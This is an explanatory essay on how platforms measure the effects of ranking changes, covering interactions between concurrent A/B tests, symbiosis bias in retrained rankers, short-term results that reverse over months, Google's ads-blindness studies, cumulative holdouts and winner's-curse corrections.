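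Google tested almost every change that might affect users, including changes to ranking algorithms, and wanted to run more experiments, faster (Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010, *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure*). According to O'Brien and Tang's 2011 summary of that paper, Google's solution relies on "orthogonal" assignment, the independent random draws for each layer described earlier. Putting two tests in the same layer protects only against interactions that somebody expected. In *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, Bing (2013) reported running over 250 experiments on a typical day, with almost every user in about 15 of them.

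Microsoft later checked how often such tests interfere with one another. Its analysts studied four major products from a group that doesn't isolate its tests, each with hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. Using a single day of data per product, they checked every pair of tests, on every metric, to see whether the effect of one test differed between the other test's control group and its changed group.

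The tests produced hundreds of thousands of p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no interaction exists. If there were no interactions at all, 5% of the p-values should fall below 0.05 and 0.1% below 0.001. The p-values for all four products very closely followed this pattern. The analysts then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits false alarms when there are many comparisons. No interaction stood out in three of the products. In the fourth, one in 50,000 combinations of a pair and a metric did, but none of these showed a change clearly helping one group and clearly harming the other. The analysts were looking for pairs like A and B, where the effect is +0.2% for some users and −0.3% for others.

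That is good evidence that large interactions are rare among tests that run on the same day, but weaker evidence about moderate ones. With 300,000 comparisons, a lone interaction passes the correction only if its estimate is at least about 5.2 standard errors from zero. At the earlier model's noise level, even the −0.5% interaction in the worked example would pass only about 40% of the time. Microsoft acknowledges that it might have missed a difference between effects of, say, 10% and 11%, but says this hardly matters for the yes-or-no decisions that most tests serve.

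The reply is sound for one launch, but errors too small to change any single decision can still add up over thousands of launches. The p-values also don't indicate whether an interaction is positive or negative, so their distribution cannot show whether tiny interactions tend to go in the same direction.

### Three ranking changes in all eight combinations

A more direct approach is to test every combination on purpose. *Deep-Learning-Based Causal Inference for Large-Scale Combinatorial Experiments*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, describes three tests on a large video-sharing platform in January 2021. Each made a major adjustment to the recommendation algorithm on one page of the app (Discover, Live or For You), which might mean giving more weight to popular authors or changing how varied the videos are. The tests targeted 4,449,470 users and assigned each user independently, so all eight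 combinations occurred. The platform's algorithm team wanted to know how much money the platform was losing by testing the changes separately.

From these users, the researchers drew a balanced sample of about 258,000 per combination and measured daily screen time on the three pages. Zhang's *Deep Learning Meets Double Machine Learning* lists the effects, which the researchers rescaled to protect the platform's data. The rescaling preserved the effects' relative sizes, but the units mean little. The last column shows the sum of the effects of the single changes.

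| Pages with the new algorithm | Measured effect | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | +0.758 | |
| Live | −0.267 | |
| For You | +1.091 | |
| Discover and Live | +0.689 | +0.491 |
| Discover and For You | +2.299 | +1.849 |
| Live and For You | +1.387 | +0.824 |
| All three | +2.121 | +1.582 |

Every combination of changes gained more than the sum of their separate effects, and all three changes together gained about a third more. If the pattern is real, the changes reinforced one another, but it could be due to chance. The significance levels in Zhang's table imply a standard error of about 0.37 for each measured effect, and so about 0.74 for the gap between the joint effect of all three changes and the sum of their separate effects. That gap is 0.54, and chance alone would produce one at least that large nearly half the time. All four gaps are positive, but they aren't four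 independent pieces of evidence, because they share the same measurements of the single changes.

Ye and colleagues go further and say that their data do not support the assumption of additivity. They report that adding the separate effects misses the true effect by 30% on average for combinations a platform would not normally observe. That average covers only two combinations, Live with For You and Discover with For You, and each gap is about one standard error. They also divided users into 1,254 subgroups and found that the joint effect of two changes often differed greatly from the sum of their separate effects. But results from small subgroups are noisy, so the measured joint effects would differ from the sums even if the true effects were perfectly additive.

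Following the usual rule of launching each change that has a significant gain of its own would also have led to the right choice here. Those changes were Discover and For You, and that pair had the highest measured effect of all eight combinations. Ye and colleagues describe the rule as common practice, partly because separate teams manage their own tests with little coordination.

The researchers propose a way to estimate the effects of untested combinations. A neural network uses data on each user to estimate how strongly that user responds to each change. The method then passes these responses through an S-shaped curve, which allows a second change to add less or more than the first. A further step corrects for bias in the network's estimates. The researchers trained the network on five of the eight combinations and predicted the other three. For the two that had significant effects, the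 average error was 1.75%. Chance error in the measured effects is several times larger, so the close match must be partly luck. The method needs far less traffic than testing every combination, but Zhang warns that it can perform poorly if the assumed curve is seriously wrong.

### LinkedIn's analysis of tests that already overlap

*Multi-Experiment Analysis*, which LinkedIn published in April 2026, uses unplanned overlaps between experiments to estimate the effect of a launch the company could actually make, such as releasing two changes together. Many changes affect only the users who reach a certain part of a page. The method sorts users into those who reached both changes, only the first, or only the second. Within each group, it compares users who saw the relevant versions, then averages the results, weighted by group size.

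LinkedIn tested several versions of the content on a subscription page at the same time as redesigns of the whole page. The best redesign raised conversions by 26.2% in the ordinary analysis, which combined users who saw different versions of the content. Among users who saw the original content, it raised conversions by 48.6%. The 26.2% figure didn't match any option the team could launch, because everyone would see the same content after the decision. The team launched the best redesign with the best content, for which the method estimated a gain of 96%. This case illustrates the method but doesn't validate it, because the true effects are unknown. LinkedIn also transformed the metric and withheld exact sample sizes.

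The method was validated on 1,000 simulated pairs of tests with known effects, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95.2% of the time. The method requires that one test not change who reaches the other. LinkedIn checks for this, and about 4% of the documented analyses failed the check. In one pair of notification tests, 21% of users who had the first test's change reached the second test, compared with 4% of users who didn't have it.

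The paper also constructs an example in which ordinary testing leads to the launch of a bad combination. Each of two changes reaches 30% of users, and 9% of users get both. Alone, the first change adds 3 units for each user it reaches and the second adds 4, but a user who gets both loses 3 units. Concurrent tests show average gains of 1.5 and 2.5, so both changes launch. Testing them in sequence leads to the same decision because, after the first launches, the second adds 4 units for 70% of the users it reaches and subtracts 6 for the other 30%, an average gain of 1.

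By the figures in LinkedIn's paper, launching both changes gives an average of 1.20 units across all users, the same as launching only the second, while launching only the first gives 0.90. The paper calls the joint launch the worst option, but it compares averages over different groups: the 30% of users whom the second change reaches, and the 51% whom at least one change reaches. Ordinary testing leads to the joint launch, which ties for the best average, but it doesn't show that 9% of users are now worse off than before either launch.

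LinkedIn has run hundreds of these analyses, but teams choose which tests to analyse together, so the results can't show how common interactions are. The number of combinations also grows too fast for the method to cover a year of launches, and the paper recommends limiting it to two or three tests at a time.

### Launches made months apart

Microsoft compared tests that ran on the same day, but most pairs of changes launched in a year are not tested at the same time. If two-week tests of the 166 changes were spread evenly over the year, only about 1,000 of the 13,695 pairs would overlap.

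For the other pairs, ordinary testing already includes the interaction. Let V₀ be the value of some metric under the January system, V₁ its value after the first launch, and so on up to V₁₆₆. The change over the year is then

V₁₆₆ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V₁₆₆ − V₁₆₅)

Each bracket is the effect of one launch on the system as it was at the time, including any interactions with earlier launches. A test run at that time estimates this effect. The brackets add up to the total effect however strongly the changes interact. Interactions therefore distort the sums in the earlier model less than you might expect from the number of pairs of changes, provided that each launch is counted at its effect when it launched and that the effects last.

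Interactions between changes make it harder to trace the result to a decision. Suppose two changes each raise a metric by 0.2% alone but by only 0.25% together. Whichever launches first has a gain of 0.2% in its launch file, and the other has 0.05%. Reversing the order would swap these figures. An ablation test that removed the first change after both launches would show a loss of 0.05%, a quarter of the gain in its file. The Shapley value, a method of dividing credit, averages over the possible orders, but no launch file contains the figures needed to calculate it.

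Microsoft's analysis covered only concurrent tests, so it is still unknown whether interactions are as rare among launches months apart. Its pairs included every test on a given day, many of which probably had little effect on anything, and changes that do nothing are unlikely to interact. Launched ranking changes, by contrast, have passed a test for an effect, and many of them act on the same ranking score. Teams can also see which other tests are running and separate the obvious conflicts, but a team working in June may not know why someone set a weight in January. The Instagram term whose gain in sessions fell from 0.066% to 0.009% after eight weeks of retuning may have interacted with later changes. To measure such interactions, a platform could take two old launches and remove neither, either one or both for four random groups of users.

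### Rankers that learn from each other's users

The argument about adding up launches also assumes that a test correctly measures the step from one system to the next. This can fail when platforms regularly retrain their rankers' prediction models on recent clicks and views. During a test, they often use data from all users for both rankers, so each ranker's performance depends partly on data from the other's users. After a full launch, new data comes only from users of the launched ranker. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

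A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a result. The current ranker gives some places to new posts by unknown authors. Many of these posts are poor, which lowers sessions by 0.3%. But users' reactions provide data on which new posts are good, and using that data raises sessions by 0.5%. A changed ranker shows far fewer new posts. It avoids the 0.3% loss, but if all users had it, the data it gathered would raise sessions by only 0.1%.

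In a test on 1% of users, both rankers use data that comes almost entirely from the current ranker's users. The changed ranker benefits from this data without losing sessions to collect it, so it shows a 0.3% gain in sessions. After a full launch, the platform keeps that 0.3% gain but loses 0.4% because the data is no longer collected, so sessions fall by 0.1%. A larger test, even with half of all users in each group, still shows a 0.3% gain because both groups share one pool of data.

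Later tests won't reveal the loss either, because both groups will use the poorer data and be affected equally. If five launches had the same result, the files would show gains of 1.5%, but the platform would have lost 0.5%. A holdout on the old ranker could also miss the loss if that ranker learned from everyone's data.

A test can also underestimate the benefit of a change. Brennan and colleagues studied a test on a global recommender system that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms, with the changed one promoting recently published items. Before the test, viewing in some control countries overlapped heavily with viewing in treated countries. People in those control countries engaged more with the promoted items than people in control countries with less overlap. This suggests that the control algorithm learned about new items from the behavior of users in treated countries.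 If so, the control group received part of the benefit, and a simple comparison would understate it. This evidence is less direct than a randomized comparison because the amount of overlap was not randomly assigned, and countries with similar tastes may also differ in other ways.

Brennan and colleagues used theory and simulation to compare three designs that reduce the bias:

- Cluster randomization puts users with similar habits in the same group, so that most of what a ranker learns about them comes from its own users. Some learning still crosses between groups.
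- Data diversion trains each ranker only on data from its own users. It removes the most obvious channel, but each ranker has less to learn from.
- Co-diversion divides the items as well as the users, so that each group can see only its own share of the posts. Both rankers then choose from a smaller collection, and analysts must assume that they can predict performance on the full collection from performance on part of it.

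Each design reduced the bias somewhat, but each has drawbacks that make it hard to use for thousands of tests a year. With data diversion, a changed ranker tested on 1% of users would learn from about 1% of the usual data, and could lose to the current ranker for that reason alone. An analyst can make the comparison fairer by training the current ranker on an equally small group and leaving the remaining users out of the analysis. But the test then shows only which ranker is better with little data, and the other may be better when trained on data from everyone.

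## Long experiments: when a short test gives the wrong sign

Adding up the effects of launches also assumes that each effect lasts. Users may tire of a new feature, learn to ignore it, or take months to decide that an app is no longer worth opening, and a two-week test ends before much of this can happen. The effect can even change sign, so that a change that helped a metric during its test later harms it, or one that looked harmful turns out to help.

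Drift depends less on how often short tests are wrong than on whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Mistakes of this kind in random directions would mostly cancel over a year, like the random effects in the earlier model. But if the long-run effects of that model's 166 launches were on average 0.05% lower than the two-week effects, the year's total would be 8.3 percentage points lower, cancelling most of the true gain of 10.8%.

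### Short and long tests usually agree

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where most of the specialists did not consider sign reversals a common problem, and evidence from three companies supports that view. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Google's researchers concluded that the short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect.

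*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to stay, and the difference persisted. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had dropped by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020 tests, time spent over three months was on average 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that these users had about 38% fewer impressions a day. In all these cases, a short test of ranking by predicted engagement would have given the right sign. But the ranked feeds also included quality terms and many other adjustments, so the results apply to each ranking system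 as a whole and can't justify each weight in it.

The Netflix and Microsoft results are weaker evidence than they seem. Netflix's 95% agreement rate includes tests that failed at both two weeks and two months. Ten of the 200 tests led to different decisions at those two points. If only 20 tests had passed at two weeks, and all ten disagreements were among them, half of the launches based on two-week results would have failed at two months. That case is extreme, but the 95% figure doesn't rule it out. The two-week and two-month results also share data when analysts average a metric over the whole test, because the first two weeks make up about a quarter of the two-month period.

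A small reversal is unlikely to meet Microsoft's standard, even if it is real. In the earlier example, a typical effect is as large as the standard error of a test, so it reaches significance in the right direction about 17% of the time. If that effect later changed sign but stayed the same size, the chance of two significant results with opposite signs would be about 3%, assuming independent errors. A company could therefore have many small reversals and detect almost none of them.

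Both comparisons also cover only the metrics the companies examined. A ranking change can have the same effect on sessions at two weeks and two months while the posts people see in those sessions get steadily worse.

### Effects that take months to appear

A short test can get an effect's sign right and still badly underestimate its size. Workshop participants from social media put the half-life of a ranking change's effect on daily active users at around one month, which is the time the effect takes to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, then at the end of a two-week test it is only 28% of its final size. A change that will eventually reduce daily users by 0.36% then shows a fall of about 0.10%, which can pass a guardrail with a margin of 0.5%. Each such test understates the loss, so the errors add up across launches. After twenty of them, the measured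 losses would total 2%, but the platform would be heading for a loss of about 7%.

Other effects fade. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment in which notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first but by 2.5% in the long run. They also cite an experiment on the music service Pandora, where the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Many launches trade a gain in one metric for a loss in another. If the gain fades, as at Pinterest, and the loss grows, as effects did at Pandora, the loss can come to outweigh the gain even though neither effect has changed sign.

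A single metric can reverse if a change has an immediate benefit and a slower cost. A simple formula for its effect on day t is

effect = a − b × (1 − e^(−t/T))

where a is the immediate gain, b is the eventual loss from changed habits, and T sets how slowly habits change. Suppose a clickbait-friendly change raises sessions by 0.20% at once, but people gradually learn that the posts disappoint them, which eventually costs 0.28%. With T at 60 days, the effect develops like this:

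| Day | Effect on sessions |
|---|---|
| 14 | +0.142% |
| 30 | +0.090% |
| 60 | +0.023% |
| 90 | −0.018% |
| 365 | −0.079% |

The effect turns negative on about day 75. Analysts who compared results at two weeks and two months would see that the gain had shrunk, perhaps until they could no longer distinguish it from noise, but they would not see harm.

### Where the sign has reversed

Sigerson and colleagues list three areas in which reversals are more common. The first is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The second is pricing on services such as Airbnb, where some people book further ahead than others, so a short test may count the early bookings lost to a higher price but miss later bookings. The third is changes to content quality or relevance, which matters most for ranking.

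Bing made its search results worse on purpose to see how users would respond. Users put more effort into refining their queries to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that judged the test by the number of queries might have approved the worse search engine.

Facebook ran a longer experiment on quality, which it called the minimal integrity holdout. It randomly assigned some users to a ranking score with fewer quality terms, which push down material such as clickbait. Removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts, had the biggest impact. After one month, the users in the experiment were more active by most metrics, and their impressions were up by around 0.4%. After two years, they were less active overall than other users.

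Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month figure from a leaked 2019 Facebook memo and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't give the size of the later fall, so it could be much smaller or much larger than the early gain. Facebook also kept changing the rest of its ranking system during those two years, and part of the difference may come from how the missing terms interacted with newer ones. Random assignment still makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. It also shows the danger of short tests, since an engineer who proposed removing the same quality terms after a month's trial could have shown higher activity on most metrics.

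YouTube saw a reversal in the opposite direction when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. Cunningham and colleagues take this account from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive quoted in a 2017 book on management, and it includes no confidence interval. Goodrow also reported that YouTube's switch in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time reduced clicks at first but raised retention later. Clicks and retention are different metrics, so this isn't strictly a reversal, but a launch rule based on clicks would have rejected the switch.

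The effect in Facebook's notification experiment took longer to reverse. The company sent some users only the few notifications most relevant to them, and usage fell. According to the company's account, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), its analysts had a hunch that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, so they let the experiment run for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended higher than in the group with the usual notifications. The analysts concluded that behaviour took a long time to shift. On Instagram, Meta (2022) sent notifications to the people on whom they would have the most additional effect, instead of the people most likely to tap. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. This result supports the idea that a tap is a poor measure of what a notification adds, though it does not show an effect reversing over time.

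In the Bing, Facebook and YouTube cases, short tests favoured changes that immediately increased activity, whether through clickbait, tabloid videos, extra notifications or search results so poor that people had to search again. If this is a general pattern, even rare reversals can add up, because they all push a platform in the same direction.

A company might not correct for this even when its staff know about it. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to convince someone that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. He said many people therefore choose the short-term benefit because it is more convenient.

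### How Google measured ads blindness

The best-documented long experiments concern ads beside Google's search results. Google's search ads group wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads become less willing to click on any ad. It called this change ads blindness and the opposite change ads sightedness.

Running an A/B test for months would not have answered the question, because the difference between the groups would combine the immediate effect of showing different adverts with any change in people's habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the change in habits is often much smaller than the immediate effect. Seasons and updates to the rest of the system also alter the immediate effect enough to hide the change in habits. The researchers found it basically impossible to remove these variations with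 a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

Google first added a post-period to its experiments. After one group has seen the changed adverts for several months, Google shows both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw earlier. This works, but Google gets no answer until the treatment ends.

To follow the change as it happened, the researchers added another group that saw the changed adverts for only one day. Google identified users by browser cookies, and each day it drew a new random set for this group from a large pool that otherwise saw the usual adverts. Each day, the one-day group and the long-term group therefore saw the same kind of adverts and differed only in what they had seen before.

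To see how the comparisons separate the two effects, suppose Google shows 10% more adverts per search. The extra adverts are less relevant, so clicks per advert immediately fall by 5%, and clicks per search rise by 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Over the following months, people become 6% less likely to click on any advert.

| Group | Adverts in past months | Adverts today | Clicks per search (usual = 100) |
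|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual | Usual | 100 |
| One-day group | Usual | 10% more | 104.5 |
| Long-term group | 10% more | 10% more | 98.2 |
| Long-term group in the post-period | 10% more | Usual | 94 |

The one-day group clicks 4.5% more than the control group, which is the immediate effect. The long-term group clicks 6% less than the one-day group, which is the learned effect, and the post-period shows the same 6% drop. Together, the two effects reduce clicks by 1.8%.

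Hohnhold and colleagues applied the one-day comparison to ten changes in the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, and exponential curves with a shared learning rate fitted these changes reasonably well. Some groups became more willing to click and others less, depending on the quality of the adverts they saw. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute this change to the relevance of the adverts that people had seen or clicked and the quality of the pages behind them.

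The researchers then built models to predict the learned effect from quality measures available in a short test. They had very few data points because each came from a study that usually treated users for about three months, so they chose simple, interpretable models to avoid overfitting. The models predicted the response to a fairly wide range of changes to the adverts, but changes to the appearance of the page were much harder to model.

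With such a prediction, a company can estimate long-term revenue before users have finished adapting. In simplified form,

revenue per search = adverts per search × clicks per advert × price per click

long-term revenue = immediate revenue × (1 + predicted learned change in clicks per advert)

In the example, with the price per click unchanged, immediate revenue rises 4.5% but long-term revenue falls 1.8%. This calculation leaves out any effect on how often people search. Google used its own models to define a long-term overall evaluation criterion, so that it could reject a change like this one after a short test.

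Google made two large changes as a result. In 2011, it changed the auction that decides which adverts appear to account for each advert's long-term effect on users. It also reduced the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this reduction benefited both users and the business, but they do not give the revenue figures.

### How the harm could have accumulated

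Suppose Google had judged each change only by short-term revenue. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post on the study, points out that adding adverts usually means using less relevant ones. Average quality therefore falls while revenue rises. If habits change at the rate used in the table for sessions, the 10% increase in adverts would show a revenue gain of about 3.2% at the end of a two-week test, and the company would approve it. Five such launches would put 61% more adverts on the page. The recorded gains would compound to 17%, but long-term revenue would fall by 8.5%.

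As with the rankers that share data, later tests would not reveal the loss, because people in both groups would be equally unwilling to click. The next team might see revenue falling across the whole service and conclude that it needs more adverts.

Google's cut in mobile adverts fits this story but doesn't prove it, because the company may have set the number too high when it designed its mobile page. The long studies do show that the amount of advertising that looked profitable in short tests could be far more than was good for the company in the long run.

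The exact size of the learned effects is also in doubt. Google could follow only cookies that survived for months, and the people who keep them may differ from other users. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would be unlikely to track advert quality so closely. They also checked that larger changes in adverts produced larger changes in behaviour. Even so, three months may be too short. In some mobile studies, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks, so the measurements may have understated the harm.

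Long exposure to adverts does not damage everything. For more than nine years, Facebook showed no adverts in the News Feeds of a random group of users. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that such a long period is useful because users can take a while to adjust their behaviour. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media* reports that, in a 2022 survey, this group put almost the same dollar value on Facebook as people who saw adverts. The survey probably missed people whom adverts had driven away for good. Still, the result is compatible with ads blindness, because people who have learned to ignore adverts may no longer mind them much.

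### Which experiments run long enough

These judgments rest on a small and unusual set of experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop, because long tests are expensive and companies reserve them mostly for major changes. Teams usually end ordinary tests early if the effect is very large in either direction, and are especially quick to do so when the results are obviously bad.

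Ordinary launch practice therefore hides both kinds of reversal. If a change looks bad at two weeks, the company drops it and never learns whether it would have recovered. Facebook continued its notification experiment only because its analysts had a hunch. If a change looks good, the company gives it to everyone and usually loses the control group it would need to see the gain turn into a loss. Only launched changes can add up to drift, yet their later effects are among the least observed.

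Companies' choices about what to publish distort the evidence the other way. Workshop participants thought the public literature overrepresents reversals because they are more interesting than unsurprising results. The published reversals may also share a direction partly because people were looking for it. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Hendrix that one of its goals was to document cases in which quality benefits platforms as well as users. A company that found clickbait profitable even after two years would have little reason to announce it. The pattern in the Facebook and YouTube cases is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about ranking, but nobody has estimated how common it is.

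Short tests also overrepresent frequent users. A person who opens an app every day is certain to enter a two-week test, while someone who opens it once a month has less than a 50% chance. If occasional users are the first to leave when a feed becomes noisier, short tests will repeatedly understate the loss. Sigerson and colleagues call the general problem activity bias.

Short and long tests that have usually agreed can stop agreeing once teams start to rely on that agreement. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that changes that raise engagement on day 7 also tend to raise it on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would rise, but for a reason unrelated to why the two measures had moved together in the past.

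Selection can also make reversals far more common among launches than among tests. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 candidates in the earlier example follow the clickbait curve above, with a true effect of +0.142% at two weeks and an eventual effect of −0.08%. Because their early effects are larger than most, about 81% of them pass, compared with 8.3% of the others. The platform therefore launches about 32 of them along with 163 ordinary changes, so about one in six launches will reverse, compared with one in fifty candidates tested. Together, those 32 launches raise sessions by about 4.5% at two weeks but eventually reduce them by 2.6%. The ordinary launches still raise sessions by more than 10%, so sessions rise over the year even though all 32 have moved the feed towards posts that people click on and later regret.

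## Holdouts that measure many launches together

A platform can measure the combined effect of a year's launches by withholding all of them from a random group of users, called a holdout. If the holdout stays on the January system until December, its results show roughly what everyone's would have been without the launches. Holidays, news and competitors affect the holdout and other users alike, so they explain little of the difference between the two groups.

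In the chain of launches described earlier, V₀ was the value of a metric under the January system and V₁₆₆ its value after the last launch. A holdout measures V₁₆₆ − V₀ directly instead of adding up separate effects, so it doesn't matter whether the changes reinforce or weaken one another, or whether their gains last. Lucky test results don't inflate the total either, because the company compares the groups using data it didn't use in its launch decisions.

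### Building and refreshing a holdout

A holdout usually contains 1% to 5% of users. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, says its system checks whether a user is in the holdout before showing them a new feature or adding them to a test. Everyone else takes part in tests and receives whatever launches, so their results also reflect the weeks some of them spent with changes the company later rejected. Datadog offers a design with a separate "winners only" group, but that leaves fewer users for ordinary tests.

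The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the size of the holdout, because the other group is so much larger. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* gives the example of a service with 10 million monthly users that holds out 2% of them, or 200,000 people. If the standard deviation of the number of posts from friends per user equals its mean, the standard error is 1/√200,000, or about 0.22% of the mean. The fall of 2.2% in the year of 166 launches would then be ten standard errors from zero. On a service with 1 million users, a 1% holdout has only 10,000 people and a standard error of 1%, so the same fall would be barely detectable. In *Holdouts*, Martini (2023), a former LinkedIn manager who now works for a software vendor, advises companies without Facebook's scale to skip 1% holdouts.

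The timing of the measurement also matters, because the latest launches have had little time to take effect. According to GrowthBook, product teams at X (formerly Twitter) added launches to a holdout for six months and measured the result in the following quarter, while the next holdout was under way. Suppose launches come at an even pace and each effect takes a month to reach half its final size, as in the earlier example of daily users. A measurement at the end of the six months then captures about 76% of the eventual total effect, and one taken three months later captures about 97%.

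The company then gives the holdout users all the launched changes and draws a new random group. This keeps the same people from missing every improvement and lets engineers delete old code, but it moves the baseline forward. A company can cover a longer period by adding the results of successive holdouts, because each one starts from the system where the last one stopped. Suppose posts from friends fall by 1.1% in each of ten half-years, and each holdout has a standard error of 1%. A decline of 1.1% in one holdout could easily be noise, but the sum of −11% would be more than three standard errors from zero. The sum would still miss any growth in an effect after its holdout ends.

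### Holdouts of one feature

Companies also use "holdout" for a group that misses only one feature. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from another software vendor, describes a Facebook test of a feature that invited people watching a game stream to join the streamer's community. After four weeks, more people had joined communities, but the main business metrics had not moved. The team launched the feature anyway and withheld it from a small group. Four months later, comparison with that group showed a double-digit increase in those metrics.

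That result shows the effect of one launch over time. The users in that group received Facebook's other changes as usual, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't measure the combined effect of those changes. The same is true of the group that saw no adverts in their News Feeds.

Statsig reports that most product teams on Facebook's core app also ran cumulative holdouts. At the start of each half-year, a team withheld its launches from 1–5% of users. At the end, it measured the difference, ended the holdout and started a new one. The schedule matched the company's goal setting and performance reviews. GrowthBook gives a similar account of Facebook and also covers X, which Statsig does not. Their agreement makes the Facebook practice credible, but both companies sell holdout software and neither cites a document from Facebook or X. Sigerson and colleagues confirm more generally that some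 platforms use long holdouts to track progress.

A team's holdout measures only the effect of that team's launches. If 30 teams each have their own holdout, the users in each one still receive the other 29 teams' changes, so no holdout measures the effect of all the launches together. Measuring the combined effect requires a universal holdout, a group of users that every team must withhold its launches from.

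### Totals that fall short of the sum

Most published accounts of holdouts compare the measured total with the sum of the gains in the launch files. At Airbnb, the sum was about twice the measured total, according to GrowthBook. Lee and Shen's *Winner's Curse* (2018) addresses the part of this gap that comes from selection. According to *MUSE* (2025), the paper examines how adding up only the significant experiments inflates the sum, and it proposes estimators to remove the bias.

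The formulas in the theory section show how such a correction can work. There, the average overstatement of a launched change was s × λ((c − m)/s), where s is the noise, c the launch bar and m the true effect. Multiplying this by the chance that the change launches gives

s × φ((c − m)/s)

which is the amount that each candidate adds, on average, to the overstatement of the total. An analyst sums this over all the tests, including those that failed, and subtracts the result from the recorded gains. Since nobody knows the true effects, the analyst needs a substitute for m. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes Lee and Shen's method as using plug-in estimates, which means putting measured effects in place of the true ones.

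This substitution can correct too much or too little. In the year of 2,000 tests, the recorded gains exceeded the true ones by 10.8 percentage points, but the plug-in calculation would subtract about 12.1. For changes whose true effect is exactly at the launch bar, it removes only about 71% of the overstatement.

Airbnb's corrected sum was still about 1.3 times the holdout's total, according to GrowthBook, which gives no confidence intervals. If the holdout showed a gain of 10, the separate launch estimates would add up to 20 before the correction and 13 after it. If the correction was accurate, selection would explain about seven-tenths of the excess. The rest could come from too small a correction, gains that faded, or launches that reduced each other's effects.

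*Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes a reader who doubted that Airbnb's correction was very effective. Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which estimates how much true effects vary across tests and pulls each measured effect towards the average accordingly. Kessler uses a related method and shows that it removes the bias on average if the company's assumptions about the spread of true effects are correct. Berman and colleagues compare several corrections and find that none is best in every case. All these methods correct only for selection, so a company would still need a holdout to learn whether the remaining gains lasted.

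The evidence from Disney Streaming is weaker. CRO Learning Hub's *Long-Run Effect Estimation*, an anonymous online guide, reports that Disney piloted a universal holdout for seven months and then adopted three months as its standard. According to the guide, the features raised engagement individually, but one feature's gains often partly displaced another's. This is plausible for a streaming service, where features compete for the same evening's viewing. However, the guide gives no figures, and the winner's curse could also make the total gain smaller than the sum of the individual estimates.

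On a page promoting its own testing software, Spotify says its holdouts have revealed cases in which individually positive experiments had negative cumulative effects over several months. It does not identify the launches or the metrics, or say how large the losses were. Martini also writes that a series of apparently successful experiments occasionally turns out to have harmed key metrics, but he gives no data either.

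If Spotify's claim is right and concerns the metrics that the tests were meant to raise, the winner's curse alone probably doesn't explain the negative total. In the earlier model, luck inflated the recorded gains, but very few launches actually lowered the tested metric. A negative total would require gains that later turned into losses, changes that interfered badly with one another, or candidates that were mostly harmful to begin with. Spotify blames interactions between changes, and gives the apparently hypothetical example of a new introduction for users that raises expectations a new recommendation algorithm then fails to meet.

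### Why the sum and the total differ

A holdout measures the size of the gap but does not identify the cause. To do that, a company needs other experiments:

| Cause | How it inflates the sum | An experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Launched changes had lucky results | Repeat their tests with new users |
| Fading | Gains shrink after the test ends | Withhold single launches for several months |
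| Interactions | Changes work less well together than apart | Test two launches in all four combinations |
| Overlap | Two changes each claim the same extra visit | Test the second change after the first has launched |

Overlap is an ordinary kind of interaction that can occur even when every feature works as intended. If a notification and a new menu would each bring the same person back on Tuesday, launching both adds only one visit.

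Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* gives an example in which one feature partly cancels another's gain, but neither test detects this because the tests ran at different times. The measured effects still add up correctly, as in the chain above, if the second test ran after the first feature launched. Interactions and overlap distort the sum mainly when teams test changes at the same time or launch a change long after testing it.

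Martini thinks the winner's curse can be the strongest cause of the gap between a holdout's result and the summed gains from individual tests, and that interactions are rarely to blame. Another cause, he says, is that analysts sometimes extend a test, drop outliers or search for a favourable group of users until the result looks good. He thinks a company should celebrate if its holdout shows 80% of the summed gains, while 20% suggests that something is wrong with its testing.

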